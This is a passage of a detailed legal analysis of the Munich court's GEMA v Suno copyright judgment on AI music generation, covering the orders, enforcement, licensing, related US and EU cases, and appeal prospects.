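- the balance of hardships favours an injunction
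- an injunction would not harm the public interest

Suno argued that a German court could not exercise this kind of discretion, which comes from the English tradition of equity. The judges answered that German law has comparable rules. Since 2021, for example, a German patent court must refuse an injunction that would cause disproportionate hardship.

The judges found the harm irreparable because Suno could not undo its use of the songs and GEMA could not know how many similar tracks other users had generated. Money could compensate for past infringement but not for an unknown number of future outputs. Suno could avoid any hardship by taking a licence, and the public could still use other music generators.

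This reasoning does not quite fit the order. The harm comes from outputs, but the American part of the injunction only forbids copying the songs to train a model. Suno had already trained v3.5 and v4, and stopping further training would not prevent those versions from producing "Big in Japan". Suno argued that the claim was pointless because the training had ended. The judges replied that under US law a defendant who stops voluntarily must show that the conduct will not recur, and Suno had not done so. The risk that Suno would train on the songs again justifies an order about future training, but the outputs of old models do not.

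GEMA's willingness to grant licences could also have helped Suno in a US court, because a judge might well conclude from it that money is an adequate remedy. Under *eBay*, courts cannot refuse an injunction solely because the rightsholder is willing to license, but they often give that willingness weight. The Munich judges instead counted it in GEMA's favour, because it meant Suno had no need to take the songs unlawfully.

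In this part, the court also wrote that Suno had knowingly violated section 1201. Earlier in the judgment, it had expressly left open whether Suno had made an honest mistake about the law. Such a mistake is quite possible, because American courts have not settled the question.

### Damages and information for the training

GEMA also won damages for the training in the United States and information about it, but only for the four pieces to which it held exclusive rights. In the official text, LG München I orders Suno to disclose and compensate for all the acts the court prohibits, including the training. The orders mention 1 July 2023 only for the acts in Germany, where the date limits how far back the claims go.

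The court held that Suno owes damages under section 504 of the US Copyright Act, which does not require fault. A copyright owner can claim its actual losses and the infringer's profits, or choose a fixed sum per work, known as statutory damages. GEMA had not claimed a fixed sum, and the court did not decide how much Suno owes.

Applying US law in a German court would have left GEMA with no right to Suno's figures, although it would have had one in a purely domestic case in either country. In an American lawsuit, GEMA would have obtained the figures through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. But discovery is part of court procedure, and German courts follow German procedure, which has no equivalent. German copyright law gives copyright owners a right to information, but it didn't apply because US law governed this part of the case.

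Cross-border lawyers call this a gap between two legal systems. The judges filled the gap by applying the good faith rule in section 242 of the German Civil Code by analogy. This seems sensible, since a right to damages is of little use to someone who cannot find out what the infringer did.

### American criticism

The sharpest American criticism, from the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, was about comity rather than the fair use analysis. The blog found nothing surprising in the part of the ruling on German law, but expected the US government to take an interest in the part on US law. It posted before the full judgment was public, so it could not assess how the judges applied the four fair use factors.

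The American government thinks that AI training does not infringe US copyright, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *German court's AI ruling 'remarkable'*. Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit* reports that Suno said the judges had misunderstood both its technology and US copyright law.

The second half of Suno's complaint is too strong. The judges knew the main cases and applied the right test, and Reed Smith thinks their finding on the outputs removed the factual basis on which AI companies usually claim fair use. The main weakness of their ruling is that the court heard no expert on US law, even though it had to settle several questions on which American judges still disagree.

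### Song lyrics in California

*Concord v Anthropic* may be the first American case to answer some of these questions for music. In March 2026, *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) described it as the only case where a fair use ruling could reasonably be expected that year. By early December, Judge Eumi Lee had not issued one.

Three music publishers, Universal, Concord and ABKCO, asked Judge Lee in March to decide without a trial that Anthropic had infringed copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic filed its own motion in April, arguing that the training was fair use and that users cause any outputs containing lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic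 asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

In Munich, Suno made a similar argument about its users and lost, but the argument has more support in US law than the Munich judges acknowledged. In *Cartoon Network v Cablevision* (2008), a federal appeal court held that the customer who presses the button on a remote video recorder makes the copy, not the company that runs the machine. The Munich judges cited an American textbook for their view that Suno was directly responsible, but they did not discuss *Cablevision*. They could have distinguished it, because the cable company had not trained its machine on the content of the programmes.

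At a daylong hearing, Lee seemed open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing, she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output at issue, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. Her questions suggest that outputs matter to her, as they did to the Munich court, though she may separate them from the training more carefully.

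A California judge also dismissed the publishers' separate claims over more than 20,000 songs but let them file an improved complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

### The record companies against Suno

Suno's own American case is still pending in Massachusetts, where the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued it in June 2024 over 560 recordings. Warner has since settled. Universal and Sony filed a second lawsuit on 18 September 2026 over 60,202 more recordings, after the judge told them not to add these to the first case (PayAuthors, *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno*, 2026). In the new suit, they also argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train its latest models, v6, on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026).

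US law allows statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, depending partly on whether the infringement was wilful. For 60,202 recordings, the total would be between about $45 million and $9 billion if every recording qualifies.

Suno again admits taking its training audio from YouTube with the download program YT-DLP. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), its defences include fair use and copyright misuse, the claim that the labels are abusing their rights.

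The evidence that worked in Munich would help the record companies less than it helped GEMA, because they own recordings and GEMA sued over compositions. Under section 114 of the US Copyright Act, someone who imitates a recording with newly made sounds does not infringe the copyright in it, however close the imitation. A Suno track with the melody of "Daddy Cool" could therefore infringe the composer's rights without infringing the record company's. The companies are also relying on market dilution, Chhabria's theory that large amounts of AI music can harm the market even if no track copies an existing song. The Munich court did not need this theory, and Alsup had rejected it in a case about books.

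A decision on fair use is still some way off. After earlier changes to the schedule, Judge F. Dennis Saylor set a deadline of 14 August 2026 for motions that could settle the question, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case* (2025). He later moved the deadline to 8 January 2027, and on 30 October 2026 he moved it again, to 22 June 2027. That same day, Suno asked him to pause the second lawsuit until he rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

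Suno told Judge Saylor that the first case may also settle whether section 1201 covers the rolling cipher. If he decides that it does not, he will contradict the Munich court on a point of American law. His ruling would not bind the German courts, and the Munich judgment has no direct effect on his case. But German judges have to apply foreign law as that country's courts do, so an appeal court in Munich could hardly ignore his ruling.

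## What must Suno do, and what follows for licences?

Suno must stop using the six songs without GEMA's consent, disclose how it used four of them and what it earned, and pay damages that nobody has calculated yet. The Munich court did not order Suno to close its German service or to license GEMA's whole repertoire. GEMA can enforce most of the orders in Germany, but it would need an American court to enforce the one about training in the United States.

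The damages in this case will probably be modest. The ruling matters more for licence negotiations, because GEMA could bring similar claims over many other songs.

### The orders

Munich Regional Court I also set the security that GEMA must provide if it wants to enforce an order before the judgment is final:

| Order | Works covered | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Stop copying the songs to train a model in the US | Six | EUR 150,000 |
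| Stop storing them in a model in Germany | Six | EUR 150,000 |
| Stop communicating them to the public by offering the generator | Six | EUR 150,000 |
| Stop copying and communicating altered versions as outputs | Six | EUR 150,000 |
| Disclose uses and revenue, and pay damages | Four | EUR 70,000 |
| Pay for a newspaper notice | None specified | EUR 10,000 |
| Pay legal fees and court costs | None specified | 110% of the sum |

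If Suno breaches one of the four bans, GEMA can ask the court to fine it up to EUR 250,000 for each breach. The money goes to the state, not to GEMA or the songwriters. The court can also order up to six months' detention, which Suno's managers would serve. Music Business Worldwide reports that in February 2026 Suno was on pace for $300 million in annual revenue. One maximum fine would be about a thousandth of that, so only repeated fines would have much effect on Suno's finances.

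The orders refer to versions v3.5 and v4, but Suno cannot escape them just by releasing a new version. German injunctions also cover conduct that is essentially the same as the infringement, and the judges expected Suno to work out what that includes. A later model that still contained "Forever Young" would probably breach the orders. GEMA would need new evidence to prove a breach, since its test covered only v3.5 and v4.

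Suno has to give GEMA an ordered list of how often and how extensively it used the songs, and of its revenue from them. The list starts on 1 July 2023 for Germany and has no start date for the American training. Suno sells subscriptions, not individual songs, so it will have to estimate how much of its income came from a song such as "Daddy Cool". It will also have to find the relevant tracks, perhaps by searching old prompts for the lyrics. The judges saw no reason to think this would be excessive work. The list could show how often the generator returns these songs, which GEMA's own test could not establish.

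The disclosure and damages orders do not cover "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young" because one of their three writers had not signed with GEMA. The claim for damages belongs to all three writers together, so the other two could not sign it over to GEMA without the third. The three may still be able to claim damages themselves.

For the other four pieces, the court decided only that Suno owes damages. GEMA needs Suno's figures to work out the amount. For the infringements in Germany, it can then choose to base the amount on its own loss, Suno's profit from the infringement, or the fee that reasonable parties would have agreed for a licence. If Suno disputes the amount, GEMA will have to sue again.

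GEMA may also publish the court's orders in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a national newspaper, at Suno's expense within six weeks of the judgment becoming final. The notice may take up a quarter of a page in the business section of a weekend edition. Suno objected that the press had already informed the public, but the judges thought the notice was justified because the legal question matters to every author whose work has been used to train a model, including those GEMA does not represent.

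The smallest sum is EUR 5,049.70 for the warning letter of January 2025. It is based on a statutory scale rather than the hours GEMA's lawyers worked. The court took the scale's basic fee of EUR 3,869 for a dispute worth EUR 600,000, multiplied it by 1.3 and added EUR 20 for expenses. Suno had argued that the letter was too superficial for it to trace the alleged infringements, but the judges held that a recipient who has doubts must ask for more evidence.

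### Enforcement before an appeal ends

An appeal does not automatically suspend the orders. GEMA can enforce them at once if it provides the security, for example through a bank guarantee. Until it does, Suno faces no fine for ignoring the bans, although further infringements could increase the damages.

GEMA can also enforce some orders early and wait on others. If it mainly wants Suno to stop delivering the songs to German users, it can provide security of EUR 150,000 for the ban on outputs, instead of EUR 600,000 for all four bans. To collect the EUR 5,049.70 early, GEMA would have to provide about EUR 5,555 in security, so it may prefer to wait for that payment.

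The security protects Suno in case a higher court overturns the judgment. GEMA would then have to compensate Suno for the losses that early enforcement had caused, even if GEMA had acted in good faith. The security does not cap this liability. Suppose Germany brings in 5% of Suno's revenue, or $15 million a year. If Suno shut down its German service for a year to comply and then won on appeal, its claim could be many times larger than the security. (It would have to show that a complete shutdown had been necessary, which seems unlikely in a case about six songs.)

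Early disclosure carries a different risk, because GEMA will already know Suno's figures if the judgment is later overturned. The EUR 250,000 fines do not apply to the disclosure order, which German courts enforce with separate penalties of up to EUR 25,000 at a time. Suno can ask the appeal court to suspend enforcement, but German courts rarely agree when the claimant has provided security.

GEMA can do little to enforce two of the orders early. It cannot publish the notice until the judgment is final, and it cannot collect damages until an amount is set.

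### Can GEMA enforce the ban on training in the United States?

If Suno trained on the songs again in Massachusetts, a German court could fine it, but German officials could collect the fine only from assets in Germany, such as subscription income that a German payment company owes Suno.

GEMA would also have to find out about the training. Suno does not publish a list of the songs it uses, so the best evidence would again be a new model that produced "Atemlos" when given the song's lyrics.

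GEMA would need an American court to enforce the ban in the United States, and its chances look poor. Germany and the United States have no treaty on recognising each other's judgments, and the 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments excludes intellectual property. American states often enforce foreign money judgments, but the statutes they use generally leave out injunctions and fines.

American judges can recognise a foreign injunction out of comity but do not have to. In *Google v Equustek* (2017), a federal judge in California temporarily blocked a Canadian order that required Google to remove search results worldwide, because it conflicted with a US law protecting online services. Suno could not use that law in the same way, but it could argue that the Munich judges had misapplied fair use and had no jurisdiction over its training.

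Damages would be easier to enforce once a German court has set an amount. Suno might still object that the Munich court had no jurisdiction over the American part. This objection would be much weaker for the German part, because Suno offered its generator in Germany. GEMA would therefore be wise to ask for separate sums for the two parts.

### Ways to comply

Suno has several ways to comply, and they cure different infringements:

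| Step | Song stored in the model in Germany | Offering the generator | Outputs in Germany | Training in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter prompts and outputs | No | Yes, if the filter is reliable | Mostly | No |
| Move the model off German servers | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| Retrain without the songs and withdraw the old models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Take a licence from GEMA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

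These answers concern the future. None of the steps removes the damages Suno already owes.

Suno could block the lyrics of the six songs, but Roh and colleagues got past its lyric filter with similar-sounding words. Suno could also compare each finished tune with the six originals. That would be harder for "Rasputin" than for "Forever Young", because the match was looser.

Output filters also conflict with early playback, because users may hear the melody before the filter detects it. If Suno checks the track before playing it, users have to wait, and the copy still exists on the server. If that server is in Germany, Suno has infringed the reproduction right even though nobody heard the track.

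Moving the model abroad would be cheaper. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel from Germany to the American east coast and back, which hardly matters when the system needs several seconds to make a song. Suno told the court in April 2026, four weeks after the hearing, that it no longer kept any model parameters on German servers. The judges disregarded this because it came too late. They added that it would not have helped anyway. Under German law, an infringer normally has to sign a binding promise, with a penalty for breaking it, to remove the risk of repetition, and Suno had not signed one.

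If Suno has moved the model, it may already comply with the ban on storing the songs in Germany. The most contested part of the ruling would then have little practical effect on Suno. But German users would still receive the outputs, and their devices would still make copies. Suno could argue that offering the generator no longer communicates the songs in Germany, because the judges mentioned the German servers when they found that offering it infringed copyright. That argument is weak, because in *Football Dataco v Sportradar*, a 2012 case about live football data, the CJEU held that a company can infringe rights in the country whose public it targets, even if its server is elsewhere.

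A model on a server in Amsterdam or Dublin would raise the same question under EU law, though not under this injunction. Suno could avoid the German infringements by moving the servers and blocking German users, but it would lose a large market over six songs.

Retraining would address the cause of the problem, but Suno would have to leave out covers, remixes and live versions of the songs as well as the originals. The new model should be about as good as the old one, but retraining a large model is expensive. If a newer version does not contain the songs, Suno could instead withdraw v3.5 and v4, which, according to the judges, it had not deactivated.

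Retraining would not protect Suno against the next claim, because GEMA could test another six songs. A company that removes works only after losing a lawsuit would have to keep paying for lawsuits and new models, and at some point a licence becomes cheaper.

A licence from GEMA would end the breach because the court banned only uses without GEMA's consent. But Suno might also need the third writer's permission for the two Alphaville songs.

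### How GEMA and Suno reacted

The judges ruled on only six works, but GEMA called the decision a landmark victory and said the court had agreed that Suno should pay for the systematic use of GEMA's repertoire. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* more carefully describes the court as finding that unlicensed training infringes copyright if the model reproduces the works in response to relatively simple prompts. A developer whose model does not do this could still argue that it needs no licence.

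GEMA has persuaded a German court to apply American law, but it has not enforced anything in the United States. Ralf Weigand, the chairman of its supervisory board, was therefore too optimistic when he said that GEMA can now "enforce our rights in countries including the United States". Its general counsel, Kai Welp, said that AI systems store "significant quantities of almost complete works" and that recent research suggests this is only a small part of what they store. He may be right about famous songs, but GEMA's evidence in this case cannot show how many other songs Suno's model contains.

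Welp also asked European lawmakers to stop AI companies from moving to countries that do not respect copyright. The concern is reasonable because Suno could easily move its model. Wolfram Weimer, the German government's culture representative, called the verdict an important signal for creators' rights, according to Claims Journal.

Suno told Music Business Worldwide that the ruling "rests on a fundamental mischaracterization of how Suno's technology works". It said it had trained its models to create new songs and had built protections into its platform.

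### GEMA's licence and Suno's other deals

GEMA presented a licence for generative AI in September 2024, four months before it sued Suno. It asks AI companies for 30% of the net income from their music generators, with a minimum payment that depends on how much music they generate. It also wants songwriters to share in the income from later uses of the generated tracks, such as streaming or background music in shops.

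The second part addresses the risk that a share of the subscription fee misses most of a track's value, since someone can generate a track for two cents and then earn money with it for years. But GEMA would have to identify such tracks among all the other music people upload, and users have little reason to declare them.

The Munich court held that Suno could avoid the injunction by taking a licence, but it did not approve these terms or decide what a fair licence would cost. The 30% rate is an opening position, and the ruling makes it harder for Suno to insist on paying nothing.

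In November 2025, ten months after GEMA sued, Suno settled with Warner Music and agreed a licensing partnership. The companies announced that new, licensed models would replace Suno's existing ones in 2026. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, although Universal and Warner have both settled with Udio, a rival music generator.

These deals do not solve Suno's problem with GEMA, because a licence for a recording does not cover the composition. The financial terms of the Warner deal are not public, so the deal does not clearly show what a composition is worth as training data.

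Suno also faces a claim from Koda, the Danish collecting society for songwriters, which sued in Copenhagen in November 2025. Koda cannot use the German rule that let GEMA add the American training to its case. But the EU's reproduction right applies in Denmark too, and Koda can cite the Munich court's reasoning about memorised songs. A Danish court does not have to follow that reasoning, but if it did, Suno would find it harder to treat the ruling as a problem confined to Germany.

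### What could musicians expect to be paid?

Any money from this case would go to the writers and publishers of the compositions. Kristina Bach could receive a share for writing "Atemlos", but Helene Fischer would receive nothing for singing it because GEMA did not sue over the recording.

If Suno earned a hypothetical $15 million a year in Germany and paid 30% of it to songwriters, they would receive $4.5 million, or roughly $45 for each of GEMA's 100,000 members if divided equally. Even if Suno's German revenue were three times as large, each member would receive only $135 a year. The real average would be lower in either case, because net income is less than revenue, GEMA has running costs, and much of the music belongs to foreign writers.

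An equal payment per song would be smaller still. If the training set contained 2 million songs, each would earn $2.25 a year from German users, and the four pieces for which Suno owes damages would earn $9 in total. A court is very unlikely to value "Daddy Cool" at $2.25, since a famous hit normally costs far more to license than an unknown song. But the calculation shows why damages for four pieces are unlikely to matter much to a company valued at $5.4 billion.

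How GEMA divides the money may therefore matter to musicians as much as the rate. Its distribution plan for 2025 had no category for AI income. Suno used this to question GEMA's right to sue, but the judges pointed out that income without its own category goes into the existing ones. Dividing AI income this way would probably favour songs that already earn well on radio or streaming services. GEMA could instead pay for every work in the training data, which would help less successful writers, or pay more for songs that appear in the outputs, if Suno can measure that.

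Even the split for a single song can be unclear. One version of the agreement for "Mambo No. 5" refers to GEMA's distribution plan, another gives each of the three parties a third, and the last has no rule. The judges said these differences did not make the agreement invalid and left the split to interpretation.

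## Can the judgment be overturned?

Higher courts could still overturn the judgment, but Suno would have to win on many separate points to have all of it set aside. The orders about training in the United States are the most vulnerable on appeal, while the ban on delivering the six songs as outputs is probably the most likely to be upheld.

### The courts above the Munich Regional Court I

An appeal goes first to the Munich Higher Regional Court, which reviews the facts and the law but normally accepts the first judges' findings of fact unless it has specific reasons to doubt them. It admits new evidence only in limited circumstances, for example if a party could not reasonably have filed it earlier. Suno could have tested its own model on the six songs before the ruling, so it may now be too late to file results from such a test. But Suno can argue that the judges should have appointed an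 expert. If the appeal judges agree, they can appoint one themselves and reconsider whether the model had memorised the songs.

After the Higher Regional Court rules, the losing party can appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which reviews only questions of law. The appeal needs permission from either court. Under its own case law, the Federal Court of Justice checks only whether lower courts researched foreign law properly, not how they interpreted it. The Munich Higher Regional Court would therefore probably be the last court to decide whether the fair use analysis is right.

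Several of the main questions concern EU law, which the CJEU interprets. Any German court may refer such a question to the CJEU, and the Federal Court of Justice normally must if the answer is unclear. The CJEU answers the question, and the German court then decides the case.

Appeals could keep Suno's case going until October 2028, and a reference to the CJEU could add about two years. The 2028 date assumes the same pace as Robert Kneschke's case about a photograph in a training dataset, which will have taken almost 27 months from the first judgment to the Federal Court of Justice's decision, due in December 2026.

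The Munich judgment binds only GEMA and Suno. Courts in Berlin or Hamburg, or another chamber of the same court, can disagree with it. Even a final judgment would bind the two parties only to its orders, not to its reasoning, so Suno could argue again in a case about other songs that parameters are not a copy. By contrast, a CJEU ruling also binds other national courts that face the same question.

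### Has Suno appealed?

Suno has probably appealed, though no appeal is publicly known. It had one month to appeal from the day its lawyers received the full written judgment. Simmons & Simmons discussed the reasoning in detail on 19 August 2026, so the deadline probably fell in September. If Suno had not appealed by then, the judgment would now be final, and GEMA would have good reason to announce that.

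Suno has not published any grounds of appeal, which a German appellant can file a month after the appeal, or later with an extension. It has publicly complained that the judges misunderstood its technology and US copyright law, so it would probably attack the findings on memorisation and fair use. Reed Smith notes that no appeal court has tested the jurisdiction over American conduct either.

An appeal also carries some risk for Suno. GEMA could cross-appeal, even after its own deadline to appeal has passed, and try to win the claim it lost over making the songs available. If GEMA does not cross-appeal, the appeal court cannot make the result worse for Suno.

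The parties could also settle, and then no higher court would rule on the dispute. Simmons & Simmons reports that Suno announced a licensing deal with the music company BMG about two weeks after the judgment. GEMA also has reasons to make deals with AI companies. On 23 July, eight days before the ruling, it launched PLAI, a licensed dataset of roughly 178,000 sound files for developers of music tools. PLAI already had a first customer, according to Reed Smith.

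### OpenAI's appeal comes first

OpenAI has appealed to the same Higher Regional Court, as GEMA confirmed in its statement on the Suno ruling. Nobody has reported a decision yet. The first judgment against OpenAI came more than eight months before the one against Suno, so the appeal judges will probably have to decide in OpenAI's case whether a model's parameters can be a copy of a work.

OpenAI's facts are weaker than Suno's. ChatGPT returned the lyrics almost word for word without internet access, as MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* points out, so it could not have looked them up. Suno's outputs differed audibly from the originals, so even if OpenAI loses, Suno can still argue that its altered melodies do not prove memorisation. If OpenAI wins on the ground that parameters can never be a copy, Suno can use the same argument.

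OpenAI may also argue, as Frosio did on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog, that the judges generalised about AI training from a few selected outputs. But the first judgment was narrower than some critics suggest. In *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), Open Future reads it as confirming that the text and data mining exception covers AI training as long as the model does not memorise the works. An appeal court could therefore uphold the ruling without making all training unlawful.

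The result of OpenAI's appeal will not bind the judges who hear Suno's, but they are unlikely to contradict a recent decision of their own court without good reason. If the court refers OpenAI's case to the CJEU, it could suspend Suno's appeal until the CJEU rules.

### *Like Company v Google*

The CJEU's first case on generative AI began with an article on a Hungarian news site. The site belongs to Like Company, which runs several news and information sites in Hungary and earns money from the advertisements on them. The article, published on 21 July 2023, reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to put freshwater dolphins in an aquarium at Lake Balaton.

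A user later asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to summarise the article. According to Rijo, the summary described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and mentioned critics who worried about the animals and the environment, but none of this was in the article.

The publisher Like Company sued Google, claiming that between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024 Google had used its articles both to train Gemini and to answer users. It relied on an EU right that protects press publishers when internet services use their publications online, rather than on copyright.

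On 3 April 2025 the Budapest court referred the case to the CJEU, as Stephenson Harwood reports. It asked four questions:

1. Does a chatbot make a press article available to the public if its answer contains part of the article?
2. Does training a language model involve reproduction?
3. If so, does the exception for text and data mining cover it?
4. Does the provider reproduce the article if a user's prompt refers to it and the chatbot displays some of its content?

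The fourth question resembles the dispute over GEMA's prompts, although Gemini, unlike Suno's generator, can look up the work while it answers.

The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, found the facts of the reference unclear and urged the CJEU to be cautious. The CJEU held its hearing on 10 March 2026, the day after the hearing in Munich. Law firms then disagreed about what would happen in September. Reed Smith listed a CJEU ruling in its key points but mentioned only an opinion further down. Hengeler Mueller, representing Google, expected the Advocate General's opinion on 3 September.

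The opinion came on 3 November. The judges were only then starting their deliberations, according to the CJEU's press release. There is no judgment yet, but one usually follows three to six months after the opinion, so it will probably come between February and May 2027.

### What the Advocate General advised

Maciej Szpunar advised the judges to answer only the two questions about the chatbot's answers. He considered the training questions hypothetical because of a lack of evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the articles, and because the publishers' right covers only "online use" of a press publication, which does not include training.

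Szpunar still discussed training, but he warns in the opinion's introduction that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he may refine them in future cases. He thinks the exception for text and data mining generally covers training, but Cornelißen reports that he requires lawful access and rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites.

Szpunar distinguished the facts in an article from the way the journalist expressed them, and said a chatbot may repeat the facts. It can infringe the publisher's right if it got around an effective barrier such as a paywall, or if its answer copies the expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the article. Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly allow chatbots to use them, but he thought the dolphin summary probably did not infringe.

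Reuters' *Setback for Google* (2026) emphasises the part of Szpunar's opinion that helps publishers, but his view on training would help Google and most other developers.

GEMA and Suno can each use parts of the opinion. Szpunar insists on lawful access, which supports the Munich court's objection to how Suno obtained the recordings. He also rejects implied consent, which weakens any argument that songwriters accepted AI use by letting people stream their songs for free.

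Szpunar's test for responsibility could help Suno more. It would hold a provider responsible if the infringing uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. Suno could argue that copies of "Daddy Cool" are not inherent in its business, which is making new songs. A court would then have to examine Suno's filters, which the Munich judges did not need to do. This argument would probably fail for early 2025, when no filter stopped GEMA from getting recognisable versions of the six songs, but it could help Suno defend later versions of the service.

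He also thinks a provider generally makes an article available when the article's expression is "systematically" recognisable in the answers. This fits the Munich court's decision to dismiss GEMA's claim for making the songs available, since one filed output per song does not show that the song is systematically recognisable in the outputs.

Szpunar's tests concern the press publishers' right, which protects investment in journalism. A copy can infringe copyright without replacing the original, so the CJEU would have to decide how much of his approach applies to songs.

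Bristows expected the CJEU to address memorisation in this case. Verfassungsblog predicted in 2025 that the court could avoid deciding whether a model is itself a copy, and that now looks more likely. If the CJEU follows Szpunar's advice, the German courts will have to answer that question or refer it to the CJEU in GEMA's cases.

### How exposed is each finding?

The table shows which court could change each finding and how likely a change seems:

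| Finding | Court that could change it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorised the songs | Munich Higher Regional Court | Moderate |
| A memorised song is a copy | German courts, and finally the CJEU | Moderate |
| The data mining exception does not cover that copy | German courts, and finally the CJEU | Low |
| Suno is responsible for the outputs | German courts, and finally the CJEU | Fairly low |
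| Offering the generator communicates the songs to the public | German courts, and finally the CJEU | High |
| German courts can rule on the US training | Munich Higher Regional Court and Federal Court of Justice | High |
| The training was not fair use | Munich Higher Regional Court | Fairly high |

The finding on memorisation rests on good musical evidence, but Suno can challenge the court's refusal to appoint an expert. Conventus Law notes that the court refused partly because Suno had offered no other explanation of the outputs. Suno can reply that it had pointed to the influence of the lyrics. The appeal judges may agree that an expert should have tested this explanation, even if they expect it to fail.

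How a court would rule on whether a memorised song is a copy is harder to predict. The EU definition of reproduction is very broad, which favours GEMA. But the CJEU has never applied it to a neural network and could require that users be able to extract the work fairly easily, which might exclude "Atemlos".

The finding about offering the generator is weaker, because the cases behind it concern works that people can retrieve whenever they like.

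Jurisdiction over the American training depends on section 131 of the German Collecting Societies Act, so the CJEU is unlikely to rule on it. German law normally bars a defendant from appealing on the ground that the first court lacked jurisdiction. But the Federal Court of Justice does not apply this bar to international jurisdiction, so Suno can argue in both higher courts that section 131 does not cover infringements abroad.

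Suno's prospects on fair use depend partly on when Judge Saylor in Massachusetts rules on its American training, which may not happen before the second half of 2027. If he finds fair use before the Munich appeal ends, the German judges could still point out that his case involved recordings and different evidence.

### Which orders would survive?

The four bans cover different acts, so most defeats would cost GEMA only some of them:

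| If a higher court decided that ... | Training in the US | Song in the model | Offering the generator | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German courts cannot rule on US acts | Falls | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| The training was fair use | Falls | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Parameters cannot be a copy | Stays | Falls | In doubt | Stays |
| The model did not memorise the songs | In doubt | Falls | Falls | In doubt |
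| The data mining exception can cover memorised songs | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Users are responsible for the outputs | Probably stays | Stays | In doubt | Falls |

If an appeal court narrowed the bans, the orders on disclosure and damages would narrow too. For example, if it overturned only the American part of the judgment, Suno would still owe damages for its infringements in Germany.

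Neither the ban on outputs nor the American ban depends on the theory that parameters are a copy. A recognisable version of "Forever Young" is a copy of the composition once Suno's server stores the track, even if the parameters that produced it are not. The American ban concerns the training copies. Both bans are less secure if the model did not memorise the songs at all. Suno could then argue that the lyrics produced the resemblance, and the judges' main reason for rejecting fair use would be much weaker.

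To use the data mining exception to overturn the ban on storing the songs, Suno would have to win three points. It would have to show that the exception covers songs that stay in a model, and that it had lawful access to the songs even though it bypassed YouTube's barrier. It would also need a ruling that GEMA's opt-out was invalid, a question the Munich court left open. If Suno had an even chance on each point, and the points were independent, its chance of winning all three would be one in eight. Even then, the ban on outputs would stand, because the exception permits copying for analysis but not delivering songs to users.

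A higher court could also reach different results for different songs. Each of the four bans covers six songs, which makes 24 separate prohibitions. If the appeal judges did not recognise "Rasputin" in Suno's output, they could dismiss the claims over that song and uphold the rest.

Suno could defeat all the claims by showing that GEMA had no right to sue. It challenged the agreements with the songwriters on that ground, but its objections differed from song to song, so the argument might succeed for only some of the six. For example, the questions about Frank Farian's power of attorney affect "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin" but not "Atemlos".
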